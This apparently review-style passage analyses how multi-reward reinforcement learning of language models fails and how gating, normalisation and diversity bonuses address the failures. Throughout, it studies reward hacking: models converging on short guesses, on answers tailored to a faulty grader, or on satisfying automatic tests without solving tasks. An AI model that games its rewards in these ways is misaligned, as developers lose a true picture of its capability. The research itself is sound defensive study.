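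If all three rewards are either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and none of these averages is changing, then Yuan and colleagues' settings for mathematics (ks = 5, λ = 1) give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the other two about 0.2 each. A wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements then earns about 0.4, and a correct answer that meets neither earns about 2.6. With equal weights of 1, the wrong answer would earn 2 and the correct one 1.

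For a reward that is either 0 or 1 with average p, the volatility factor (the standard deviation divided by the average) is √((1 − p)/p), which rises as p falls. For accuracy and format, the factor is therefore another way of giving more weight to rewards that the model seldom receives.

Yuan and colleagues report that removing any one of the three factors lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to between 56.3% and 57.1%. But each result comes from a single run, and changing the constants while keeping all three factors produced accuracies from 54.5% to 60.7%. The evidence that adaptation helps is much stronger than the evidence that it needs these three factors.

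It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting the weights and how much from giving accuracy a large weight. The only unequal fixed weights they report, 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two rewards, reached 45.9%. With those weights, a wrong answer that meets both formal requirements still earns as much as a correct one that meets neither. They report no run with fixed weights near 2.6 and 0.2, and none with accuracy as the only reward.

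### Citations and open-ended questions

In a second experiment, models answered questions from three retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citing passages that support the answer. Equal weights again favoured the easier reward. One model wrote a fluent, properly cited paragraph about a government department instead of giving the name the question asked for, Rob Davies, which appeared in the passages.

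On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, equal weights raised the citation score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. With adaptive weights, the model scored 65.3 for correctness and 77.0 for citations. Averaged over both rewards and two sets of questions, Qwen scored 59.1 with adaptive weights and 51.0 with equal ones, while Llama scored 75.6 and 59.2. The rise in Llama's correctness from 21.7 to 65.3 is large enough to need an independent check. Training and evaluation used the same automatic test of correctness, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the test.

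The third experiment used open-ended prompts, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored each response for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training raised Qwen's mean score from 57.9 to 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with adaptive weights. Llama's mean score rose from 77.8 to 81.0 and 81.6, respectively. The choice of weights made little difference because the scores for the three qualities were highly correlated, as are the components of the Human Development Index. ArmoRM also supplied the test scores, and no other judge checked the responses, so the results show that training raised ArmoRM's ratings but not whether people would prefer the responses.

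### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues use a small model to explain how two legitimate rewards can combine so badly. One reward is primary, such as correctness, and the other is auxiliary, such as brevity. At each prompt, a language model can take an easy action, such as guessing in a few words, or the intended action, such as working through the problem. (It can also do something useless that earns nothing.)

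Two numbers describe the task. The compatibility, here 0.1, is the chance that a response earns both rewards, whichever of the two actions produced it. In the remaining cases, the easy action earns only the auxiliary reward. The intended action then earns only the primary reward with a probability equal to the success rate, here 0.9, and otherwise earns nothing. With equal weights of 1, the average sums are

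easy: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10

intended: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.01.

The easy action wins because it always earns something, while the intended action sometimes fails. Suppose that correctness is really worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1. The true values are then

easy: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

intended: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.829.

The sum and the true reward rank the two actions in opposite orders, which makes the two rewards a hackable pair. If brevity really mattered as much as correctness, the easy action would be better and there would be no hacking.

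Li and colleagues prove that GRPO drives the probability of the easy action towards 1, even if the language model starts out strongly preferring the intended one. The proof makes these assumptions:

- There are two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and only the three actions described above.
- The rule that combines the rewards treats them alike. One reward counts for more than none, and both count for at least as much as one.
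- The compatibility and the success rate are both below 1.
- Every update equals its average value, without the randomness of real sampling and without the limits that developers usually place on how far each update can go.

The model also assumes that some action always earns the auxiliary reward, which is realistic for brevity but not for a reward that takes effort to earn. The theorem describes only where training ends up, and getting there can take very long. In one calculation with a success rate of 0.9 and a compatibility of 0.1, the language model initially chose the intended action 45% of the time and the easy one 5%. Training first made the intended action more common, but after about 10,000 updates the language model chose the easy action 99% of the time, so early progress on the primary reward does not rule out a later collapse.

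### How small the auxiliary weight must be

An obvious remedy is to lower the weight of the auxiliary reward. Let the primary reward have weight wP and the auxiliary reward wA. The two actions earn the same amount when both rewards are satisfied, so only the remaining cases matter. There the easy action earns wA and the intended action earns wP times the success rate on average. The intended action therefore has the higher average sum only if

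wA / wP < success rate.

A ratio of 0.8 is low enough when the success rate is 0.9. A harder problem with a success rate of 0.3 needs a ratio below 0.3, because each success has to make up for more failures. Compatibility has no effect on this condition.

The condition is exact for training methods that optimize the average sum. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the weight. Suppose that eight responses to a hard problem are all wrong, two short and six long. The short ones each have a sum of wA and the long ones 0, so their advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 whether wA is 0.5 or 0.001. At a success rate of 0.1, eight serious attempts all fail 43% of the time, so such groups are common on hard problems.

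Li and colleagues calculated the highest safe ratio of auxiliary to primary weight for groups of eight responses when no response can earn both rewards. A value of 1 means that any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and 0 means that none of the ratios they tried was safe, the lowest being 0.001.

| Success rate | Following the average sum | GRPO, starting with 85% intended and 5% easy | GRPO, starting with 10% intended and 60% easy |
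|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

With GRPO, the auxiliary weight can be larger on easy problems than on hard ones, so a single weight for a whole set of problems has to be small enough for the hardest. At success rates of 0.2 and below, GRPO led to the easy action at every ratio tested, even from the more favourable start.

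### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues replace the sum with a gate, which they call Trust-Anchored Gating. For a primary reward P and an auxiliary reward Q, the combined reward is

P × (1 + λQ) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward can add. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. In the example with two actions, the easy one now averages 0.10 and the intended one 0.505. The intended action keeps its lead at any success rate above zero and any compatibility below 1, and Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to it.

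Li and colleagues choose the primary reward automatically. They train a separate copy of the language model on each reward for 300 steps and measure how far each copy drifts from the original. They pick the reward that causes the least drift, because the original model would almost never use a shortcut such as always giving the same answer, so learning one causes more drift.

They measure drift on text generated by the trained copy, as the average per-token log ratio of the copy's probability to the original model's. The original model's own text would hardly ever contain the shortcut, so measuring drift there would largely miss it. In tests with two sizes of Qwen3, auxiliary rewards caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift as the correctness reward did, so the method always picked correctness.

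Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can cause little drift without being a good reward. If a reward gave every response the same score, every advantage would be zero, so it would cause no drift and the method would select it.

### Experiments with the gate

Li and colleagues trained models on hard mathematics problems with correctness as the primary reward. One auxiliary reward went to responses under 200 tokens. Another went to responses with a negative final answer, to imitate a faulty grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

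| Training | Pass@4 with the brevity reward | Average length (tokens) | Pass@4 with the negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| The smaller of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and a brevity reward, the model learned to print a guess in about nine tokens. The guesses still beat the untrained model, probably because the untrained model usually hit the 512-token response limit. The gate lowered pass@4 by about five points compared with training on correctness alone, and made responses 44% shorter.

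The guessing model scores higher than the gated model on the equal-weight sum. On a single attempt, the guessing model was correct 20.7% of the time and always short, for a sum of 1.207. The gated model was correct 43.8% of the time and short 70.5% of the time, for a sum of 1.143.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, GRPO failed in a different way, because it did not maximise even the score it was given. The model it produced was correct 20.0% of the time and always short, so its average weighted sum was 0.28. The gated model would have scored 0.46 on the same sum. This failure fits Li and colleagues' point that standardising can cancel the weight. The untrained model was correct on only 4.9% of single attempts. At that rate, at least two thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct response, and in those groups the auxiliary weight makes no difference.

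Taking the smaller of the two rewards also failed, although the same rule can select a balanced output that no weighted sum can reach. This rule rewards only responses that are both correct and short. Guesses met both conditions about 20% of the time, while responses from the model trained on correctness alone met them only 12% of the time. The gate also gives half the reward for long correct answers, so working through a problem is rewarded more than guessing.

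Other tests of lower weights gave inconsistent results. With the negative-answer reward, a weight of 0.1 was safe for the 4-billion-parameter model but not for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues tried several weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but in every case nearly all final answers became negative and accuracy fell to 2–3%, compared with 31% under the gate. The gate's own setting, λ, mattered much less. In the brevity test, the smaller model's accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4.

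The gate also preserved correctness in programming tasks with a reward for speed. The larger model's pass@4 was 0.595 with the gate, 0.593 with the correctness reward alone and 0.350 with equal weights. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model and the negative-answer reward, accuracy with equal weights matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4%.

The gate worked less well when two Llama models were rewarded for brevity. Training on correctness alone reached 77% accuracy on both models. With the gate, accuracy was 66% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 63% on the 8-billion-parameter model. Equal weights also kept accuracy on the larger model between 55% and 62%.

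Li and colleagues chose auxiliary rewards that they expected a model to exploit, so their experiments show how a sum can fail and how a gate can prevent that failure, but not how often the combinations developers normally use would fail.

### Normalising each reward first

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, standardise each reward within the group before adding, instead of standardising the sum, to equalise the rewards' effective weights. They prove that, in a large group with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the ordinary GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, these correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward first makes both correlations 0.71.

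The researchers tested MO-GRPO on translation from English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model translating into Japanese gradually avoided difficult words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated translations from ordinary GRPO better than the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, and those from MO-GRPO better than the untrained model's 68.8% of the time.

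A Qwen model's results are harder to explain. The judge preferred the model's translations after MO-GRPO training 88.8% of the time, although neither reward had risen by more than 0.01. The judge must have been responding to something the two rewards hardly measured.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same normalisation for a different reason: standardising the sum of the rewards discards information. Two responses with sums of 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do two responses with sums of 0 and 2. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so a response that earns both rewards has a stronger effect. It then rescales the advantages over the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

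The paper also claims that GDPO helps when three responses each have a reward sum of 1, with the first two earning one reward and the third earning the other. With equal weights it doesn't help, because each response's standardised scores on the two rewards are exact opposites. Every response therefore gets a combined score of zero, as in ordinary GRPO.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On AIME problems, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3% higher for a 4-billion-parameter one, and more responses stayed within the length limit. GDPO also did better in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics test with equal weights, where its accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 37.5% for ordinary GRPO. Their adaptive weights raised GDPO's accuracy to 57.2%.

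But normalisation doesn't remove the advantage of an easy reward, and can increase it. Suppose in a group of eight responses, six are correct but long, one is wrong but short, and one is wrong and long. The table gives each response's advantage.

| Response | Number | Sum standardised | Each reward standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 6 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
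| Wrong and long | 1 | −2.65 | −2.11 |

Standardising first gives more credit for a reward that few responses in the group have earned. In this example, few responses earned the brevity reward, so the short wrong answer gets more than four times the advantage of a correct one.

Li and colleagues later found that MO-GRPO collapsed much as the plain sum did. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pass@4 was 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.021 with the negative-answer reward. They did not test GDPO, but it differs from MO-GRPO only in the final rescaling, which doesn't change how the responses in a group compare.

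Their small model suggests why normalisation worked for Yuan and colleagues but not here. In calculations with a success rate of 0.9, MO-GRPO could keep the intended action if the compatibility was above about 0.18, but ended with the easy action below that. At a success rate of 0.8, the threshold was 0.49. A correct solution can usually also have the right format and stay under 2,800 tokens, so those rewards are highly compatible. Correct solutions under 200 tokens are much rarer, and correct negative answers are rare by construction.

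### Rewarding an expanding Pareto front

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, address a different weakness of fixed weights, namely that they cannot reach compromises in a dent in the Pareto front. Their first method tests the language model after each training step and compares its score profile with the best ones so far. The hypervolume is the volume of the space of possible profiles that at least one of these models equals or beats on every score. If the new model increases the hypervolume by an amount h, the program multiplies all rewards in the next step by

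0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(h).

The multiplier is 0.5 when the model adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. This encourages steps in directions that have just extended the front but doesn't change the ratio between the weights.

Lu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, using three training methods and three sets of weights. The multiplier improved all three scores, averaged over the Pareto front, in four of the nine combinations of method and weights. With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly under two of the three methods.

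The gains under GRPO are particularly doubtful because the multiplier is the same for every response in a group, so it cancels out of the standard GRPO advantage. Unless the implementation used a different formula, the reported differences for GRPO, such as accuracy rising from 0.832 to 0.850 in one setting and falling from 0.832 to 0.825 in another, may only reflect variation between runs.

The second method changes the weights according to how each reward would move the language model's parameters. It gives more weight to rewards that would move them further and in a direction that agrees with the other rewards. Under GRPO, it matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights (0.836) and shortened the average response from 831 to 650 tokens. The weight on brevity quickly fell to about 0.2 because the model had little left to learn about writing briefly.

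Even with fixed weights, accuracy stayed at 0.83 or higher under GRPO in these tests, so there was no collapse to correct. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains for two models in which shorter responses consistently lowered accuracy, which are the cases where the choice between rewards matters most.

### What a gate requires

Liu and colleagues also found that adjusting weights can fail to have the intended effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another, even with per-reward normalisation. They instead used a gate, which they credit to earlier work, to make the easier reward depend on the harder one. Models trained this way did better on the priority reward than models trained only with a higher weight on it. Adjusting the weights also had more of the intended effect once the gate was in place.

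All these gates depend on one reward that developers can trust. In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a set of tests can provide this reward, though a program that detects the tests may pass them without solving the task. The language model must also earn the trusted reward at least occasionally, because if every response in a group fails, all the gated rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The method also needs a clear order of priority among the rewards, and Li and colleagues leave tasks with several equally important rewards to future work.

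Because a short story has no answer key, a developer could use a judge model's rating as the gate. But a template that the judge wrongly rates as excellent would then pass every time, and auxiliary rewards for brevity or format would only favour its shortest or tidiest version.

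## Scoring open-ended text for quality and diversity

Even if a judge model never overrated a template, training a language model to maximise the judge's ratings would still narrow what it writes. Neither writing the second-best story nor alternating between two stories that tie for best would raise its rating.

### How a small gap in reward becomes a large gap in probability

Maximising reward alone ends with all the probability on the top-scoring response. To limit this, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the formula for the best result under this penalty:

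p(x) = π(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z.

Here p(x) is the probability of response x after training, π(x) is its probability under the original model, R(x) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two responses,

p(x1) / p(x2) = π(x1) / π(x2) × exp((R(x1) − R(x2)) / β).

Suppose the original model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a loom, and a judge rates the river metaphor at 0.80 and the loom at 0.75. With β = 0.01, the trained model uses the river e^5 (about 148) times as often as the loom. If these were its only metaphors, 99.3% of its answers would use the river. Both metaphors are good, and a gap of 0.05 could easily be noise in the ratings.

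With β = 0.1, the river's share is only 62%, but the stronger penalty also keeps more bad metaphors. If the original model wrote a metaphor rated 0.5 as often as the river, that metaphor would now be only 20 times rarer than the river, whereas β = 0.01 would practically eliminate it.

The penalty can preserve the original model's variety, but it can't add any. When two responses have equal rewards, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. He et al. point out that a good response the original model hardly ever produced therefore remains rare.

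### Sameness within and between models

Alignment trains a language model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured its effect on diversity in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2026). They used the procedure from NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark that groups answers with the same meaning and counts the groups. They drew ten answers to each open-ended request from two versions of Llama-3-8B, Meta's 2024 model.

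The unaligned base version gave an average of 8.13 distinct answers out of ten, and the aligned version gave 2.58. The average rating from a reward model was 1.28 for the base version and 7.62 for the aligned one, so some of the base version's variety probably came from answers that didn't do what the user asked.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 100 real user requests that each had many acceptable answers. They collected 50 answers per request from each model, then averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers from the same model to the same request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs drawn at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

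Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the range of candidate words to the model's confidence and is supposed to increase diversity. Similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61.2% of cases.

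Two answers to one request share a topic and usually a format, so they will be similar even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study by Jiang and colleagues exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale only. Neither group collected answers from people, so it is unknown how similar 50 human answers would be.

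The two papers also disagree about their best-known example, metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and many other comparisons appeared occasionally. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, rivers accounted for 90.2% and weaving for only 3.3%. The answers therefore do concentrate, but on one metaphor instead of two. Time was also among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

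Since models already write the rare metaphors occasionally in response to an ordinary prompt, a different prompt may elicit more of them without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased diversity as measured with embeddings.

### Ratings that favour sameness

Part of the narrowing comes from what the ratings measure. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, from 25 people per example. Reward models and judge models matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about the answers, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A single reward does not show this disagreement. If half the readers love a story and half dislike it, its average rating may be slightly below that of a story everyone finds acceptable, and the formula above turns that into a large difference.

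*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay prompted by the models of 2024, argues that preference data mostly predict popularity and that benchmarks evaluate one sample at a time. According to the essay, ordinary people asked to rate poems prefer those by models whose outputs have become uniform. If so, collecting more ratings of single poems would reinforce that uniformity.

Judge models also tend to favour longer answers. Researchers can correct for length, but this removes only one bias, and in the earlier experiments with direct alignment algorithms, over-optimisation continued even with this correction.

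The essay proposes tests that score a series of outputs. In one, a model is repeatedly asked to name whatever word comes to mind, and the score depends on how many different words it produces and how long it takes to repeat one. In another, a model repeatedly summarises a story and expands the summary, and the score is the number of rounds before two successive expansions match. A program that outputs random words would do very well on both. These tests therefore need a separate check on quality, which some of the essay's other proposals include.

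### Adding a bonus for being different

Methods such as GRPO sample several responses to each prompt, so a program can measure each response's distance from the others in its group and reward it. The simplest rule multiplies the distance by a weight λ and adds the result to the quality score. The table compares this rule, with λ = 2, to one that multiplies quality by distance. The group contains five stories, three of which are copies of a template. Two copies have a distance of 0 from each other, and any other pair has a distance of 1.

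| Response | Number | Quality | Average distance | Quality + 2 × distance | Quality × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
| Different story | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.70 |
| Gibberish | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.10 |

The average sum is 2.04, so GRPO would make the gibberish more likely and the template less likely. This happens for any λ above 1.8. The average product is 0.40, so with the product as the score, GRPO would make the different story more likely and the gibberish less likely, and would neither reward nor penalize the template.

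Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested additive diversity bonuses on mathematics problems, where they could check accuracy. One measure compares a response's wording with that of the others in its group, and the other is the share of its formulas that no other response contains. When they gave every response the bonus, the model wrote extremely long responses, which increased the bonus, and accuracy fell severely. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

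Their method, DIVER, therefore uses a gate. With d for distance, the reward is

1 + λ × min(d, σ) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

The cap σ limits how much a correct answer can gain from being unusual, and λ shrinks during training so that the model explores early and concentrates on accuracy later. The gate matters most on hard problems, where all the responses in a group may be wrong. In such a group, GRPO without the gate would encourage the most unusual mistakes, however small the bonus, just as it can encourage short wrong answers.

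Hu and colleagues also claim to prove that an additive bonus of their form leaves the best policy unchanged for any λ, but this holds only if every finished response is treated as equally diverse. They give the bonus in steps, each equal to the change in diversity as the response grows. Bonuses of this kind can be harmless, but these steps add up to the diversity of the finished response, which differs between responses. If λ is 2 and there is no discounting, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9 receives 1.8, while a correct answer with a diversity of 0.1 receives 1.2. The experiment that gave the bonus to every response shows why the gate is necessary.

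With the gate, diversity and accuracy improved together. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks and three broader tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Broader tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| GRPO with a looser limit on updates | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Entropy-RL, which keeps word choices uncertain | 41.8 | 56.0 |
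| DIVER with both diversity measures | 43.1 | 58.8 |

DIVER's responses remained varied during training, while Entropy-RL's became more alike. The benefit was larger with repeated attempts. On the 2025 AIME competition problems, DIVER solved 50.0% at least once in 32 attempts, 6.7 points more than Entropy-RL. This suggests that the model had learned more ways to reach a solution, but useful variety was easy to identify because the answers could be checked for correctness. For stories, a developer would have to replace correctness with a threshold on a judge's rating.

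### Multiplying quality by difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) avoids the threshold with a method called DARLING. The reward for each response is its quality multiplied by its total distance from the others in the group:

quality(yi) × [d(yi, y1) + d(yi, y2) + ...].

A trained classifier determines which responses differ, so a reworded response should get little reward. As with the product rules in evolutionary search, a low-quality response gets little or no reward for being different, and a response identical to all the others gets none.

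The researchers trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 real user requests. Among the methods they compared, DARLING had the best win rates on the general benchmarks AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and the most diverse outputs in both meaning and wording. It also gave better combinations of quality and diversity than GRPO when they varied the sampling temperature. These results are the most direct evidence that a combined score can improve open-ended text. However, both benchmarks use judge models to pick the winners, so the win rates depend partly on those models' preferences.

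GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying quality by diversity can rank imperfect models in the wrong order. Suppose answers A and B are both good, with a reward of 1, C is worthless, with a reward of 0, and each model is scored on two sampled answers. A model that always returns A has zero diversity, so it scores zero. A model that returns A half the time and C half the time often produces one of each, so it scores higher. Alternating between A and B still scores best, so the best-scoring behaviour is the right one, but a model could get worse before reaching it.

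GARDO uses multiplication more cautiously to train an image generator. He and colleagues first compute each image's advantage from its quality alone. If the advantage is positive, they multiply it by the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group. Otherwise, they leave it unchanged. In the example with five stories, the average quality is 0.64, so the template and the different story start with positive advantages. The template's nearest neighbour is a copy at distance zero, so its advantage falls to zero. The gibberish keeps its negative advantage however unusual it is.

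GARDO also limits the penalty for leaving the original model to the roughly 10% of images whose reward is most suspiciously high compared with the ratings of two other models, and it periodically replaces the original model with a newer copy. The table shows results when the reward came from GenEval, which tests whether an image has the requested objects, colours and positions. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

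| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO with a penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The diversity factor raised diversity by a quarter and improved the HPSv3 score without lowering the GenEval score. Diversity rose less, from 19.89 to 21.60, when the reward was for rendering text correctly. The ordinary penalty gave the highest HPSv3 score in both tasks but slowed learning, so the choice depends on how much the GenEval score matters.

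### Training for many readers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose replacing the single reward with a distribution of rewards. Suppose 60% of readers want a sad ending and 40% want a funny one, and each rates the ending they want 1 and the other 0. The average rating is 0.6 for sad endings and 0.4 for funny ones, so a model trained in the ordinary way ends up writing only sad stories.

Their method, ROSA, draws a reader and a group of stories and counts only the highest rating that this reader gives to any of them:

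score = average over readers R and groups y1 to yn of max(R(y1), ..., R(yn)).

If the model writes sad endings with probability p and the group has two stories, the score is

0.6 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.4 × (1 − p²).

The score is highest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.76, compared with 0.6 for a model that writes only sad endings. With eight stories in a group, the best p falls to about 0.51, because a group that large nearly always contains both kinds. The group size therefore affects the mixture, much as a weight would. An ending that no reader wants adds nothing to the score, so the model isn't rewarded for variety alone.

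In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model on mathematics with four rewards, each for correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. In a second experiment, eight automatic judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the correct solution, depending on the setup. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training or two rules that lower the scores of answers on which judges disagree.

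None of these experiments used stories or other creative writing. ROSA also requires someone to supply rewards that differ in useful ways. Judge models that score text alike would provide little of that variation, but separate ratings from many people, like those Jiang and colleagues collected, could provide it.

### Combining a base model with an aligned one

Wang and colleagues recover some of the variety lost in alignment without further training. Their method, BACo, combines the base and aligned versions of a model, choosing at each step which one supplies the next token. In the best variant, the aligned model supplies punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model supplies the next word when its most likely choice has a probability below a threshold, because several continuations are then plausible. BACo switches models only between words. When someone asks for a holiday destination,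 the base model can suggest an unusual place while the aligned model keeps the answer coherent.

A higher threshold gives the base model more turns. For example, if its likeliest word has a probability of 0.4, the base model takes over at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3. Raising the threshold therefore increases diversity but usually lowers quality somewhat.

Four human annotators compared BACo with the aligned model alone. On requests from NoveltyBench, they preferred BACo's sets of answers for diversity 79.0% of the time and rated the quality of its answers at 4.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.83 for the aligned model. The differences were smaller on real user requests, where they preferred BACo's sets 63.9% of the time and rated quality at 3.83 for BACo and 3.44 for the aligned model. The reward model's quality scores were almost identical, at 5.85 for BACo and 5.93 for the aligned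 model, so they did not reflect the improvement in quality that the annotators saw.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the similarity test from *Artificial Hivemind* with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At the same quality score, 15% of BACo's results had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p sampling, so most results were still similar. Pairing two aligned Llama models instead of a base and an aligned one had almost no benefit, which fits the finding that different aligned models tend to give similar answers.

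BACo needs access to a base model, which companies often don't release. When its threshold strongly favours diversity, one of the two models may end the response too early.

### Generating many ideas at once

Users of closed models can still change the prompt. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write eight-sentence stories, alternative uses for everyday objects, and slogans. They generated 150 outputs for each of 12 prompts with every combination of model and method.

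No single quality metric suits all three tasks, so the researchers used a different one for each and standardised the scores within each task before averaging across tasks. A high score therefore means that an output is above the experiment's average for its task, not that it is good by any outside standard.

The method that used the fewest extra tokens, about 10% more, told the model to stand out from other responses to the same task. It raised the average distance between outputs by 0.04 to 0.06 and improved quality by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, depending on the model. In a stronger method, the model proposed five broad directions for a task and then generated 30 outputs in each. Combined with the instruction to stand out, this raised the average distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini.

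Showing GPT-5.4 three earlier outputs, its own and two others, and asking for something different also raised the distance by 0.17. But this method generates a first set of outputs and then replaces it, so it used 3.7 times as many tokens as simple generation, compared with 1.6 times for the five directions.

For slogans, the quality metric was the share of phrases that other slogans for the same task did not reuse. This also measures diversity, so a more varied set of slogans automatically scored higher on both quality and diversity. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated their analysis without slogans, and the instruction to stand out still improved quality with every method. The five directions without that instruction no longer showed a reliable gain, so the double counting had affected the conclusion about that method. The other quality scores were also automatic, and no person rated the outputs.

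### Wording, meaning and ideas

The ranking of these methods depends on whether diversity means different wording or different ideas. Four elaborate sentences comparing time to a river can share hardly any words but contain only one idea. "Time is a river", "Time is a thief", "Time is a loom" and "Time is a candle" share most of their words but contain four ideas. The first set would score higher on a measure of wording, and the second on a count of ideas.

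Wang and colleagues compared methods on 11 diversity metrics, some for wording and some for meaning. They paired each diversity metric with two quality metrics and adjusted each method's settings to trace a curve of quality against diversity. Coverage is the area under a method's curve, and dominance is the share of the overall Pareto front that the method contributes.

| Method | Coverage, wording | Coverage, meaning | Dominance, wording (%) | Dominance, meaning (%) |
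|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 0.098 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Aligned model | 0.269 | 0.104 | 49.0 | 29.2 |
| BACo | 0.445 | 0.360 | 24.9 | 40.5 |

On dominance, the aligned model ranks first for wording and BACo ranks first for meaning. The aligned model's lead comes mainly from high sampling temperatures, at which it wrote long, poor responses with unusual wording. Choosing at random between the base and aligned models for each word also compares better with BACo on wording than on meaning. On NoveltyBench, this method's coverage for wording came within 0.002 of the best version of BACo, but its coverage for meaning was 0.409 compared with 0.452.

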